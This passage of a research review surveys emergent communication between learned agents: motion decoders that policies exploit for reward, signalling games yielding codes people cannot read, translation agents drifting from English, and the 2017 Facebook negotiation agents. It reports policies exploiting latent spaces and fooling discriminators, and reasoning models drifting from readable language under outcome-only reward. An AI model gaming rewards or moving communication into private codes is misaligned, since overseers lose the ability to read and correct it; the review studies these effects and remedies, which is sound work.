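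Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* that good reconstructions can be misleading. They used two hours of mostly kickboxing recordings to train simulated fighters that have to keep their balance. A VAE-based controller reproduced 99.8% of the recorded clips when the encoder supplied the codes. With random codes, it kept the fighter upright for ten seconds in only 10.2% of 1,000 trials.

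This doesn't necessarily contradict the smooth random walks in Ling and colleagues' experiment, because the tests differ. Ling's characters have no physics and can't fall over, whereas one bad action can topple a simulated fighter. Tan and colleagues also describe their sampling as uniform, which would sample the sparse outer regions more often than a Gaussian does. A touch gesture is closer to the animated character, since a slightly odd code only makes the gesture slightly odd. Still, Tan and colleagues' result means that accurate reconstructions are weak evidence of how well the decoder handles codes the encoder never produced.

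One response is to bound the space so that a policy can't move outward indefinitely. *Walk Like Dogs* (2025), which describes a controller for four-legged robots, does this by putting the codes on the surface of a sphere. A bounded space is not enough by itself, though. When Tan and colleagues used a sphere alone, the fighters survived in 0.1% of the random trials. Survival rose to 99.8% when they also trained the decoder on random points of the sphere, pulling its actions there toward those of an expert controller. The pull was stronger near the codes of recorded movements and for actions that a second network rated as unconvincing. The gesture decoder had no comparable training on random codes.

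### Natural pieces in an unnatural order

A policy can also misuse a decoder even when each movement looks normal on its own. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to return tennis balls. Five amateur players supplied five hours of separate strokes and steps, and a policy learned to combine them. The researchers warn that an unconstrained policy "can easily exploit this space". For example, it may switch back and forth between ways of running as it approaches the ball. The motion is then jittery, but the robot still hits the ball and collects the reward.

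Their remedy uses the formula above with a μ and σ that depend on what the robot is doing. A separate network, trained along with the decoder, predicts which codes are normal in the current situation. If λ is 2, the policy can move a code number at most 0.2 from its usual value when the normal spread is 0.1, and at most 2 when the spread is 1. *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also measures the policy's choices from a predicted centre, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the centre alone isn't enough, because a policy with no limit on its offsets can still choose codes far from it.

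They also let the policy bypass the decoder for the wrist that holds the racket. The recordings were too inaccurate for that joint, so the policy controls it directly and is penalized for large corrections. With these measures, the physical robot sustained rallies with human players. The bypass shows a general limit of the method. A decoder can't supply precision that its recordings lack, and the recordings don't constrain any direct control that the designer adds to compensate.

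Jitter also appears in other designs. *ASE* (2022) presents a controller trained to behave naturally for any code, but reports that abrupt changes of code could still make the character twitch between skills. *Versatile Physics-based Character Control with Hybrid Latent Representation* (2025) reports the same kind of jitter in models that used only a fixed set of discrete codes, and attributes it to the lack of a continuous code to link successive movements.

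The two-instant gestures had a similar problem. Each covered so little time that almost any pair of short finger movements could pass for human, and nothing made the next gesture continue from it. Stacking helps because one code determines the movement over ten instants, and the decoder has learned from recordings how those instants follow one another.

Another option is to reward natural movement directly. *AMP* (2021) does this with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell recorded movements from generated ones, whereas a decoder controls style only indirectly. In *AMP*'s comparison, though, policies that acted through a decoder learned new tasks faster. *ASE* combines the two methods by having the policy act through a trained controller and adding a discriminator's score to the task reward. Earlier researchers had found that policies learn to fool a fixed discriminator, but this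 largely stopped when the policy also had to act through the controller. For touch gestures, a discriminator could score several gestures in a row. It would have less to correct than in a running robot, since people often lift their fingers and start again somewhere else.

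## Signalling games from scratch: codes that work and that people cannot read

The gesture agents could draw on recordings of human hands, but most agents in emergent communication research have no human data, so their codes show what joint training produces by itself. The agents' worlds are small enough for researchers to work out what many of the symbols stand for.

### A questioner and an answerer

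Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, built a question-and-answer game for two agents. The answerer sees one of 64 objects, each with a color, a style and a shape that can take four values apiece. The questioner can't see the object, and its task is to name the values of two given properties in a given order. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then guesses the two values. Both agents receive 1 if the whole guess is right and −10 if it isn't.

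The agents trained on 80% of the objects and learned to answer almost perfectly in every version of the game. Kottur and colleagues then tested them on the remaining objects, which combine familiar colors, styles and shapes in new ways. A random guess would be right one time in sixteen.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Does the answerer remember the first round? | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
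| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

When the agents had 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the question and used its two replies to identify the whole object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. The questioner then picked out the two properties it needed. This comes close to identity collapse. It also explains why the agents scored poorly on new objects, for which they had never settled on a code.

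The questioner used its first symbol to name the whole task, with one symbol for color and shape, another for color and style, and the last for style and shape. Its second symbol had no consistent use. The answerer used its two replies jointly to pick out one of the 16 possible pairs of values, so a single reply meant nothing by itself. With three questions and twelve answers, the agents could instead have used one question per property and one answer per value.

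The code became regular only when Kottur and colleagues cut the number of possible answers to four and erased the answerer's memory between rounds. The questioner now used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the color. In either round, the reply 2 meant "square" after Y, and 4 meant "red" after X. Such a code is *compositional*, meaning that its messages are made of parts that keep their meaning from one message to the next.

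The experiment changed the vocabulary and the memory together, but the smaller vocabulary alone would probably not have been enough. Two replies, each using one of four symbols, give 16 combinations, one for each pair of values. An answerer that remembers the first question can identify the task, and it can match combinations to pairs in 16! ways, or about 21 trillion, nearly all of them irregular.

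Without memory, each reply can depend only on the object and the current question. Suppose that the questioner chooses both questions from the task alone, as the trained one did. Every combination of two replies is needed to distinguish the possible answers, so a perfect score requires the replies to depend only on the two properties in the task. The three pairs of properties therefore need three different pairs of questions. With only three questions available, the color-and-shape task and the color-and-style task share exactly one question, and the reply to it can depend only on color. By the same reasoning, the reply to another question depends only on shape, and the reply to the third only on style.

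A regular code is easier to learn, because 3 questions and 12 answers cover every object. But it's still arbitrary, since 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 equally regular codes would earn the same reward. Kottur and colleagues did not test whether people could learn their code. According to *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), earlier research found no link between how compositional a code is and how well it extends to new objects, but did find that new listeners, which were also neural networks, learn compositional codes more easily.

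### Agents that can discuss random noise

A dictionary helps only if each symbol stands for something. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested whether the symbols do when agents communicate about photographs. They repeated an earlier game by Lazaridou and colleagues in which a sender and a receiver see two photographs of different kinds of thing. The sender knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, and the receiver has to pick it out. In a harder version, the receiver sees the same two kinds of thing but in different photographs from the sender's. This should push the agents to name the kind, such as "beaver", instead of some detail of the picture.

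On new photographs, the agents succeeded 100% of the time in the easier game and 83% in the harder one. Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Guessing would have succeeded 50% of the time, but the agents from the easier game still succeeded 95% of the time and those from the harder game 87%, slightly more than on photographs, which they had trained on.

When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which image in a pair of noise images was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of 1,000 pairs. This suggests that a symbol describes how the target differs from the other image, as the phrase "the bigger one" does, though nobody knows what the agents compare. A list that translated symbol 12 as "dog" would therefore not help a person who took over as receiver.

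The agents' internal representations support the same conclusion. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similarly each agent's network represents every pair of images. In the easier game, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated almost perfectly with each other (0.98) but only weakly with those in the original image data (0.33). A cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the original data but 0.94 for the sender. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27.

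Bouchacourt and Baroni's inference that the agents extracted no information about concepts goes a little further than the results allow. In the harder game, the two agents never see the same photograph, so a score of 83% requires some feature that different pictures of a beaver share. The noise test shows that the agents don't need concepts to succeed, but not that they never use anything related to them.

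### Long words for common things

The networks' biases can affect which code emerges. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) found a bias that pushes codes away from the human tendency to keep common words short. In the experiment, a speaker received one of 1,000 inputs, the most common of which came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The speaker could send up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40, and a listener had to identify the input.

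The pairs that learned the game identified over 99% of the inputs, but their messages averaged 29.4 symbols. Common English words average 3.68, and strings typed at random on a 40-key keyboard average 21.3. The most common inputs had the longest messages, the reverse of the pattern in human language.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Even before training, listener networks represented long messages more distinctly than short ones, which made the long ones easier to tell apart. Untrained speakers had no length bias and were not penalized for extra symbols, whereas people need more effort to say or write more. Joint training therefore followed the listener's bias toward long messages.

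When the researchers added a penalty of 0.5 per symbol to the training objective, the average message length fell to 7.22 and the agents used shorter messages for common inputs. Training also became slower and succeeded less often. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reviews three such mismatches between networks and people, each of which researchers resolved by building in a suitable bias. Here the penalty made the message lengths more human, but it did not make the arbitrary symbols easier to understand.

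### Messages made by an autoencoder

A learned code space could help in a different way from the gesture decoder, by tying messages to what the sender observes. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021), each agent has its own autoencoder. One network turns the agent's view into 128 numbers, and the autoencoder compresses these into a short discrete code, which the agent broadcasts as its message. Reinforcement learning trains the agents to act on the messages they receive, but not to choose what to send.

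| Game | No messages | Messages learned from reward | Autoencoder messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the other agent's photograph (average reward) | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.348 |
| Open the red door before the blue one (average reward) | 0.123 | 0.174 | 0.984 |
| Reach a hidden goal (average steps) | 169.0 | 184.8 | 103.5 |

Agents that learned their messages from reward did hardly better than agents that sent none. Lin and colleagues also tried adding reinforcement learning to choose messages on top of the autoencoder's code, but this lowered performance in the first two games and made little difference in the third. They suspect that learning to speak and to listen at the same time makes the training signal too erratic.

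The autoencoder helped the agents, but there is little evidence that people could read its messages. Lin and colleagues grouped about 4,096 messages from the door game by similarity and looked at the views that went with them. One group corresponded to moments when the red door was open, but they did not ask anyone to use the messages. Each agent also learns its own code, so the same message may mean different things when different agents send it, and a person might have to learn each teammate's code separately.

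This design is almost the reverse of the gesture decoder, because it ties the signals to the sender's view but leaves their form open. Neither design makes a signal mean what a person would expect. The sender also passes on whatever it observes without selecting what matters, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. In effect, they deliberately built a compressed version of identity collapse into the system, and it worked well for the task.

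### Tokens with positions on a map

Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, tested their codes on people. In most signalling games, every symbol is equally different from every other. Tucker and colleagues instead gave each symbol, or *token*, a learned position in a continuous space. Noise shifts the message on its way to the listener, who may then confuse a token with one nearby.

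The agents played a picture game with six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The listener scored 1 for choosing the right picture, 0.75 for confusing two animals or two vehicles, and 0 for confusing an animal with a vehicle. The agents therefore benefit from placing the animal tokens close together and the vehicle tokens somewhere else. If that happens, the position of an unfamiliar token is a clue to its meaning.

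For the human test, Tucker and colleagues drew the tokens as dots on a two-dimensional map. Eight dots had English labels such as "dog" or "truck", and one had none. Online workers saw a picture of an animal and a picture of a vehicle, neither of a kind labeled on the map, and had to choose the one that the unlabeled dot stood for. The study collected 2,093 valid answers from 253 people.

People chose correctly 70% of the time on average across five separately trained models, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 66% with a comparison map based on BERT, a language model trained on human text, but the difference between 70% and 66% was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Scores for the five models ranged from 49% to 79%. The worst model had not learned the game properly, and without it the advantage over BERT becomes highly significant. Tucker and colleagues report both comparisons,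 but the one with all five models is safer because they identified the outlier after seeing the results.

People could interpret a signal they had never seen before, but they had a lot of help. They only had to judge whether the dot lay among the animals or the vehicles, and the labels showed them where each group was. The designers had also built the distinction between animals and vehicles into the reward. Training used the picture classes to teach the speaker a separate token for each class, but did not fix the tokens' positions.

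Communication in the other direction was harder. Tucker and colleagues trained listeners with 100 labeled examples and with tokens placed according to BERT's representation of the class names. They then gave the listeners descriptions people had written. The listeners picked the right picture 70% of the time for familiar classes but only 56% for new ones.

*Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, 2022) describes a later method in the same line of work that penalises complex codes and produces vocabularies about the same size as human ones, though people cannot tell from a vocabulary's size what its words mean.

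### Recent claims of interpretable languages

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often describe emergent codes as interpretable or human-like, but few base this on tests with people. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports five "hallmark features of natural language" in agents that search a small grid for items. Each of the two agents knows the value of one item, and they have to pick up the more valuable one together. At every step they can exchange one of four symbols. A simple statistical classifier could recover the items' positions and values from the messages more often than chance, but the researchers did not test whether people could.

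In one of their experiments, two agents that had trained together succeeded in 98.7% of games, but an agent playing with an exact copy of itself succeeded in only 6.5%. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's signals but not its own. Adding a third agent to the training group raised success with a copy to 94.4%, and having agents also train with copies of themselves raised it to 96.8%. Training with more partners makes a code more widely shared among agents, but it still doesn't connect the code to anything a person knows. Arbitrariness, one of the five hallmarks, is also the property that keeps outsiders from understanding the code.

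Bhardwaj (2025), in *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, calls a learned code "human-understandable" based on the author's own reading of vocabulary tables. In the clearest case, agents described twelve combinations of shape and color with six letters. Red shapes used b, d and e, and blue shapes used c, f and a in the same patterns, so a red T was "ee" and a blue T was "aa". Someone with the table could probably learn this code, but "ee" doesn't suggest a red T to anyone without it. *AI Mother Tongue* (2025) likewise bases its claim on a shared list of discrete codes and a dictionary that links them to task signals.

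Other researchers use a program as the reader:

- *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) trains a small language model on an emergent code and then measures how well it learns human languages from limited text.
- Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, translate codes into natural language without any paired examples. They found that codes from games with more varied content were easier to translate.
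- *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) extracts rules from messages automatically, because interpreting them by hand takes so much work.
- *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) reports that a classifier identified an agent's situation from its symbols 58% of the time, against 25% for guessing and 100% for a code designed by people. The paper describes the emergent code as opaque.

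Most of these measurements can detect regularity in a code but not whether a person would understand it, because their results stay the same when the symbols are consistently shuffled, as in the signalling game. Swapping "dog" and "cat" throughout a language, for example, would mislead a reader but leave the scores unchanged. A classifier trained on the shuffled messages recovers just as much as before, because it learns what the messages mean from examples. *Topographic similarity*, a common measure of compositionality that Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also use, checks whether similar meanings have similar messages. In its usual form it depends only on which symbols match, so shuffling doesn't affect it. Nor does shuffling change message length or vocabulary size. Accurate translations could still help people, but they would be reading the translation and not the code.

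### Regular codes and readable codes

The restrictions that made codes more regular all changed how much agents could communicate or how burdensome communication was. Kottur and colleagues combined a small vocabulary with an answerer that had no memory, Chaabouni and colleagues penalised each symbol, and Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues added partners. Codes became readable only when the designers also connected signals to something people already knew, as Tucker and colleagues did with the labels on their maps.

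Resemblance can provide that connection. In *Learning to Draw* (2021), Mihai and Hare had a sender sketch a photograph with 20 straight lines, while a receiver had to find the photograph among 100. Agents trained only on success in the game communicated well, but people could not decipher their sketches. Mihai and Hare then added a second objective, which rewarded sketches that produced responses similar to the photograph's in a vision network trained on ordinary images. This objective penalises shuffling the signals, because a sketch of a cat that stands for a dog resembles the wrong photograph. The sketches became easier for people to interpret, with little or no loss of performance, and in a small pilot people could play the game with the drawing agent.

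Another way is to let a person help create the code. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) had 69 people work with a computer agent to agree on names for objects. Each side could observe only part of the information. The agent has a generative model that links names to categories. When the person proposes a name, the agent compares how probable its category for the object is under the proposed name and under its current one. It always accepts the proposed name if the category is at least as probable under that name. Otherwise, it accepts in proportion to the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, if the category is half as probable under the proposed name, the agent accepts half the time.

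Pairs of people and agents became better at sorting the objects. The agent's names also matched the combined information more closely than those of an agent that learned alone. But it did not differ significantly from an agent that accepted every name. The results therefore support building names together with people, but they do not show that the generative model itself helped.

The most direct way to connect agents' messages to human language is to train the agents on it. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught agents to produce and interpret descriptions in a language defined by people, and these agents outperformed others that had to invent a code. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, however, a hand-designed code was less efficient than the emergent one, so the effect of readability on performance seems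 to depend on the task and the language. Messages in human words can also be hard for people to understand once efficiency matters. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people used a model's messages to pick the right flag out of ten. They were correct 85% of the time with its natural descriptions, but only 43% of the time with its compressed one-word messages.

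## Translating through English: measuring how fast a human language is lost

Measuring how far agents drift from a human language requires a task where researchers know what each message should have been. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built one from translation. One agent translates French into English and passes the English to a second agent, which translates it into German. Each agent is a small neural network first trained on its own step using translated TED talks, so the messages between them start as real English. Lee and colleagues then tuned the pair on photo captions, rewarding only the final German translation.

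Every caption in Lee and colleagues' dataset exists in English, French and German. The basic tuning doesn't use the English captions, so they can serve as reference translations for the agents' English messages. Lee and colleagues compared the messages with these references using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. French-to-English BLEU tracks drift, and French-to-German BLEU tracks success at the task. A negotiation or a navigation game has no such reference, because many different messages would be reasonable at any point. Even with a reference, BLEU is imperfect, since a good paraphrase shares fewer words with it and scores lower.

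They also had to cap each message at the length of the French sentence, because the first agent gained nothing by stopping and tended to repeat the same word. That repetition alone would have lowered BLEU.

### Tuning on the German alone

For a French caption with the German version De, the first agent produces an English message m. Its reward is

R = log p_B(De | m),

where p_B is the probability that the second agent, B, assigns to the correct German after reading m. The first agent learns by a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. Agent B learns at the same time to assign the correct German a higher probability. The English affects this reward only through B's reading of it, so the relabelling argument from the signalling game applies.

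| What Lee and colleagues tuned | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (both agents as first trained) | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with an image term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a fluency term (general text) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with fluency (general text) and image terms | 23.65 | 27.87 |
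| Both, with a fluency term (captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, with fluency (captions) and image terms | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Joint tuning raised the German score by 8.2 points and lowered the English score by 14.8. Tuning only the second agent, with the first frozen, raised the German score by 6.1 points, so most of the gain didn't require any drift.

One caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. It never mentioned a man, but the German translation did. In another run, the agents used "punk" to mean "child". The messages for 35 captions with "child" in the English key contained "punk" 15 times, although nothing in the training data connects the two words. The English word had acquired a new meaning that only the two agents shared, much as "blick" could come to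 mean "cat" in the signalling game.

Tuning damaged the agents' use of grammar words most. When Lee and colleagues tested the tuned agents on TED talks, the unconstrained agent reproduced 22% of the instances of "to", while an agent with both extra terms reproduced 62%. The difference was much smaller for nouns, at 38% and 43%. The researchers suggest that the German reward depends mainly on content words, so the agents can neglect the rest.

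### Fluent English with the wrong meaning

The first remedy adds a *fluency* term to the reward:

R = log p_B(De | m) + β_LM · log p_LM(m).

Here p_LM is the probability that a separate language model trained on English text assigns to the message, and β_LM is a weight. When that model was trained on WikiText103, a general corpus, English BLEU recovered from 12.38 to 21.63.

The fluency term depends on the message but not on the French, so it can't detect when a fluent sentence has nothing to do with the caption. Lee and colleagues give an invented example in which the agent has to convey two elephants and a lion. Without constraints, it might send "floopy globber". With the fluency term, it might send "democracy is a political system", which is good English and earns a high reward if B has learned to read it as two elephants and a lion.

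The real messages stayed closer to the captions than that, probably because both agents began with English. But the fluency-trained agent left out the colour of the old man's jacket, and some words still changed meaning. The agent also began to overuse quotation marks, which are common in the text language models learn from but rare in captions.

To tie the words to their meanings, Lee and colleagues used the photo that belongs to each caption:

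R = log p_B(De | m) + β_G · log p_G(Img | m).

A separate network, trained to match captions with photos, estimates p_G, the probability of the right photo given the message. If the agents use "punk" for "child", the message fits the photo less well and the reward falls. The full system adds both terms to the German reward. With a language model trained on captions, the system scored 26.24 in English, within a point of its starting score, and Lee and colleagues found no swapped words in its messages.

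The image term did little to improve English BLEU without the fluency term, because a jumble of the right nouns can still identify a photo. The image term also protects only what a photo can show. In a negotiation, for example, there is no picture to check the word "tomorrow" against.

### Why the constraints also helped the German

Every constrained system in the table translated into German better than the unconstrained one. The unconstrained agents could have sent exactly the same messages, so the constraints can't have raised the best possible German score. They must have made a good solution easier to learn.

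Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints confine the agents to "a more stable language space". Agent B can already process English, but it has to relearn part of that skill whenever its partner's messages drift. The variation between runs fits this explanation. The standard deviation of German scores was 1.48 without constraints and 0.12 with the general fluency term, though each figure comes from only three runs.

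The helper networks also brought in knowledge that the agents lacked. The image network and some of the language models had learned from English photo captions. Caption training can't fully explain the higher scores, because the general language model raised the German score by 2.4 points without any special training of that kind.

A weak learning method may explain some of the rest. A single score for a whole sentence gives the first agent little guidance about which words to change. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with a method that passes B's error signal back through the individual words. Its unconstrained agents reached 27.11 in German, close to the constrained systems of Lee and colleagues.

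A theorem appears to support the opposite conclusion. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, consider a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering and is rewarded only for a correct answer. They measure drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output. They prove that such a reward permits unlimited drift, while supervised training on a fixed set of examples keeps drift below some finite bound. They also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

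The theorem is compatible with the translation results because it compares the best possible models under each limit, whereas Lee and colleagues measured what training found. The theorem also counts the answer as part of the language. A model with a perfect score puts all its probability on one answer, while human language leaves some for others, so the divergence becomes infinite even if the reasoning reads like ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller reply that if human-like but wrong reasoning is followed by a correct answer, the meaning of that reasoning has changed. Their proof doesn't establish how much reward a model must give up for a given amount of readability, and they have not yet tested that trade-off.

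### Seeded iterated learning

Fluency terms require a suitable language model, and image terms require a set of photos. Lu and colleagues instead changed the training schedule. They borrowed from *iterated learning*, a theory of language evolution in which each generation learns from a limited sample of what the previous one produced. Regular patterns survive better than irregular ones because a learner can pick them up from fewer examples.

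Their algorithm, *seeded iterated learning*, starts with a pair of pretrained agents, the students. In the translation game, each round runs as follows:

1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the two teachers jointly on the German reward for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the French-to-English teacher translate French captions, choosing the most probable word each time.
4. Train the French-to-English student to imitate these translations for 200 steps.
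5. Freeze that student and train its English-to-German partner on its messages for 300 steps.
6. Discard the teachers and start the next round from the updated students.

In other versions of iterated learning, each new student starts from random weights and would have no English to preserve. Here the student is "seeded", meaning it continues from the previous round. Lu and colleagues also tried returning to the original pretrained agent each round, but the German score soon stopped improving.

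The short imitation phase should pass on the teacher's useful habits and filter out its oddities. In most rounds, a language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

The main competing method was *supervised self-play*. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for methods that combine joint training with imitation of human examples. In Lu and colleagues' version, the agents keep training on the translated TED talks while they train on the German reward, and a weight α sets how much the talks count. The last column below shows how often an image network, given a message, picked the right photo out of 20. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

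| Method | French to English | French to German | Right photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
| First agent frozen | 29.39 | 22.02 | 21.9% |
| Joint training | 14.50 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| Joint training with a length cap | 23.41 | 26.94 | 18.9% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
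| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English score at its starting level. Supervised self-play with α = 1 came close, and its messages identified the photo slightly more often. Neither method produced good English. For "a man in a harness climbing a rock wall", the agent trained with seeded iterated learning produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". The pretrained agent had also failed on this caption, producing "a man named after a rock man".

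Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to choose the better of two English sentences, sometimes with the French original in view. Participants who saw the French preferred seeded iterated learning to unconstrained joint training 88% of the time. Its lead over supervised self-play, 63% to 38%, was not statistically significant. People clearly preferred the human captions to all the machine versions. These results support the automatic measures of drift, but the study didn't test whether people could use the protocol, because no participant had to take the second agent's place and work from its partner's messages.

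The resets also have to continue. When Lu and colleagues switched to ordinary joint training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German score kept rising.

### Two ways to stay close to English

The fluency term and supervised self-play both pull the agent toward English, and Lu and colleagues derive them from the two directions of the KL divergence. Let P be the agent's distribution over messages and Q the distribution of human English. Then

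KL(P‖Q) = −H(P) − E_P[log Q]

KL(Q‖P) = −H(Q) − E_Q[log P],

where H measures how varied a distribution is, and E_P and E_Q are averages over messages from the agent and from people. Minimising the first rewards the agent for messages that are probable in English, which is the fluency term, and also for variety. In the second, H(Q) is fixed, so the agent can only assign more probability to what people write. That is ordinary supervised learning.

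The two methods therefore fail in different ways. An agent can satisfy the fluency term by using only a small, safe part of English. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, the agent trained with that term used 2,438 different words or word pieces on the captions, down from 2,867 before tuning. Supervised learning penalises an agent for forgetting the rest of the language, but it permits some odd messages as long as the human ones remain probable. When Lu and colleagues minimised the full KL(P‖Q), both scores were worse than with no constraint, mainly because the reward for variety encouraged random words.

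### Adding human examples to the teacher

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for longer in a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, and found a weakness in each method. With supervised self-play, the agents' English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. The table above doesn't show this because it reports each method at its best German score. A larger α could delay the collapse but made the German somewhat worse. With seeded iterated learning, the English didn't collapse, but the agents assigned human translations a much lower probability than those trained with supervised self-play did. They never train on human text again after pretraining, so their English can be regular but slightly different from what people write.

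The combined algorithm changes only the second step of each round. The teachers now minimise

task loss + α × error on the human examples,

and the students imitate them as before. This version avoided the collapse, achieved the highest English score of the methods compared and matched the others in German. It modelled human translations better than plain seeded iterated learning, though still not as well as supervised self-play. Training for 200,000 steps took 24 hours, compared with 18 for seeded iterated learning and 17 for unconstrained training.

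Lu and colleagues suspect that supervised self-play collapses because its two objectives begin to conflict. At the point of collapse, the weight changes that would improve the German started to point away from those that would improve the fit to human examples. The combined method showed no such trend. Its students only imitate, so they don't have to follow both objectives at once. The timing fits this explanation, but the researchers say they don't know how the conflict would cause the drift.

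### Penalties, resets and hard limits

An agent will still drift under a penalty if drifting raises its reward enough. Suppose β_LM is 0.1 and a drifted message has a log probability of −50 under the language model, compared with −20 for a normal sentence. The drifted message loses 3 points, so the agent gains from using it if it makes the correct German more than e³ ≈ 20 times as probable. For a ten-word German sentence, this means making each word only about 35% more probable on average.

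A decoder with fixed weights, like the one between the gesture agents, avoids this drawback and needs no repeated resets. If it can't produce "table table table", no reward will make the agents send that message. Some dialogue agents use a fixed decoder, so the reward changes only which latent code they choose.

The translation experiments use two hard limits, both crude. Freezing the first agent preserves its English completely, but the German score is about 5 to 6 points lower than that of the best constrained systems. The length cap in Lu and colleagues' experiment recovered 9 points of English and lowered the German score by 0.2. But a language model still assigned the capped messages probabilities almost as low as those of the uncapped ones, so the cap mostly removed repetition.

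As with the gestures, a decoder would still not settle what the words mean. The image term ties words to meanings for visible things, and continued practice on human translations does so more generally. Agents can still develop some private conventions even when they learn from human examples. When Lowe and colleagues trained 50 agents on the same 10,000 English image descriptions combined with joint play, the agents did slightly better with their own partners than with others.

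In the pinch-to-zoom experiment, keeping the partner fixed was enough for the interface to learn the human protocol. Freezing the English-to-German agent would be the equivalent here, since the first agent would have to send English that the frozen agent already understands. Neither team reports trying this, but it would rule out private meanings that both agents have to learn. The first agent could still exploit mistakes in how the frozen agent reads English.

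## Dialogue agents that choose a latent action instead of words

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate in English and froze one of the two partners, which neither translation team tried. Later work used their negotiation game for the most direct measured comparison between agents that choose words and agents that choose codes for a frozen decoder.

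Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 to each player. They exchange messages until one marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters the division. If the entries differ, both score 0. The players don't share a reward, since any item one player gets is lost to the other. But each player's score depends only on the final division, so it doesn't reward using English.

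Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between online workers, trained a network to imitate them, and then had copies of the network practise against each other. When both copies learned, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers let only one copy learn. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they trained it once on the human dialogues.

### The legend of the shutdown

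In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the agents down because they had invented their own language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) recalls the episode and gives an example of the shorthand, "i i can i i i everything else", which supposedly meant that the speaker wanted three items and the partner could have the rest.

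The researchers stopped the private language because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, not because they were afraid. A Facebook spokesperson explained in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that they stopped it "because it wasn't what they set out to investigate". The work continued afterwards. The dates are also evidence against a shutdown out of fear. The paper described the frozen partner as a routine training choice in June, before The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) rebutted the headlines on 1 August.

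### Good English that annoys people

Lewis and colleagues tested their agents on people, who believed they were negotiating with another person. Some agents planned by simulating the rest of the conversation before each message. In the scores below, a failed negotiation counts as 0.

| Agent | Score against the simulated partner | Score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
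|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

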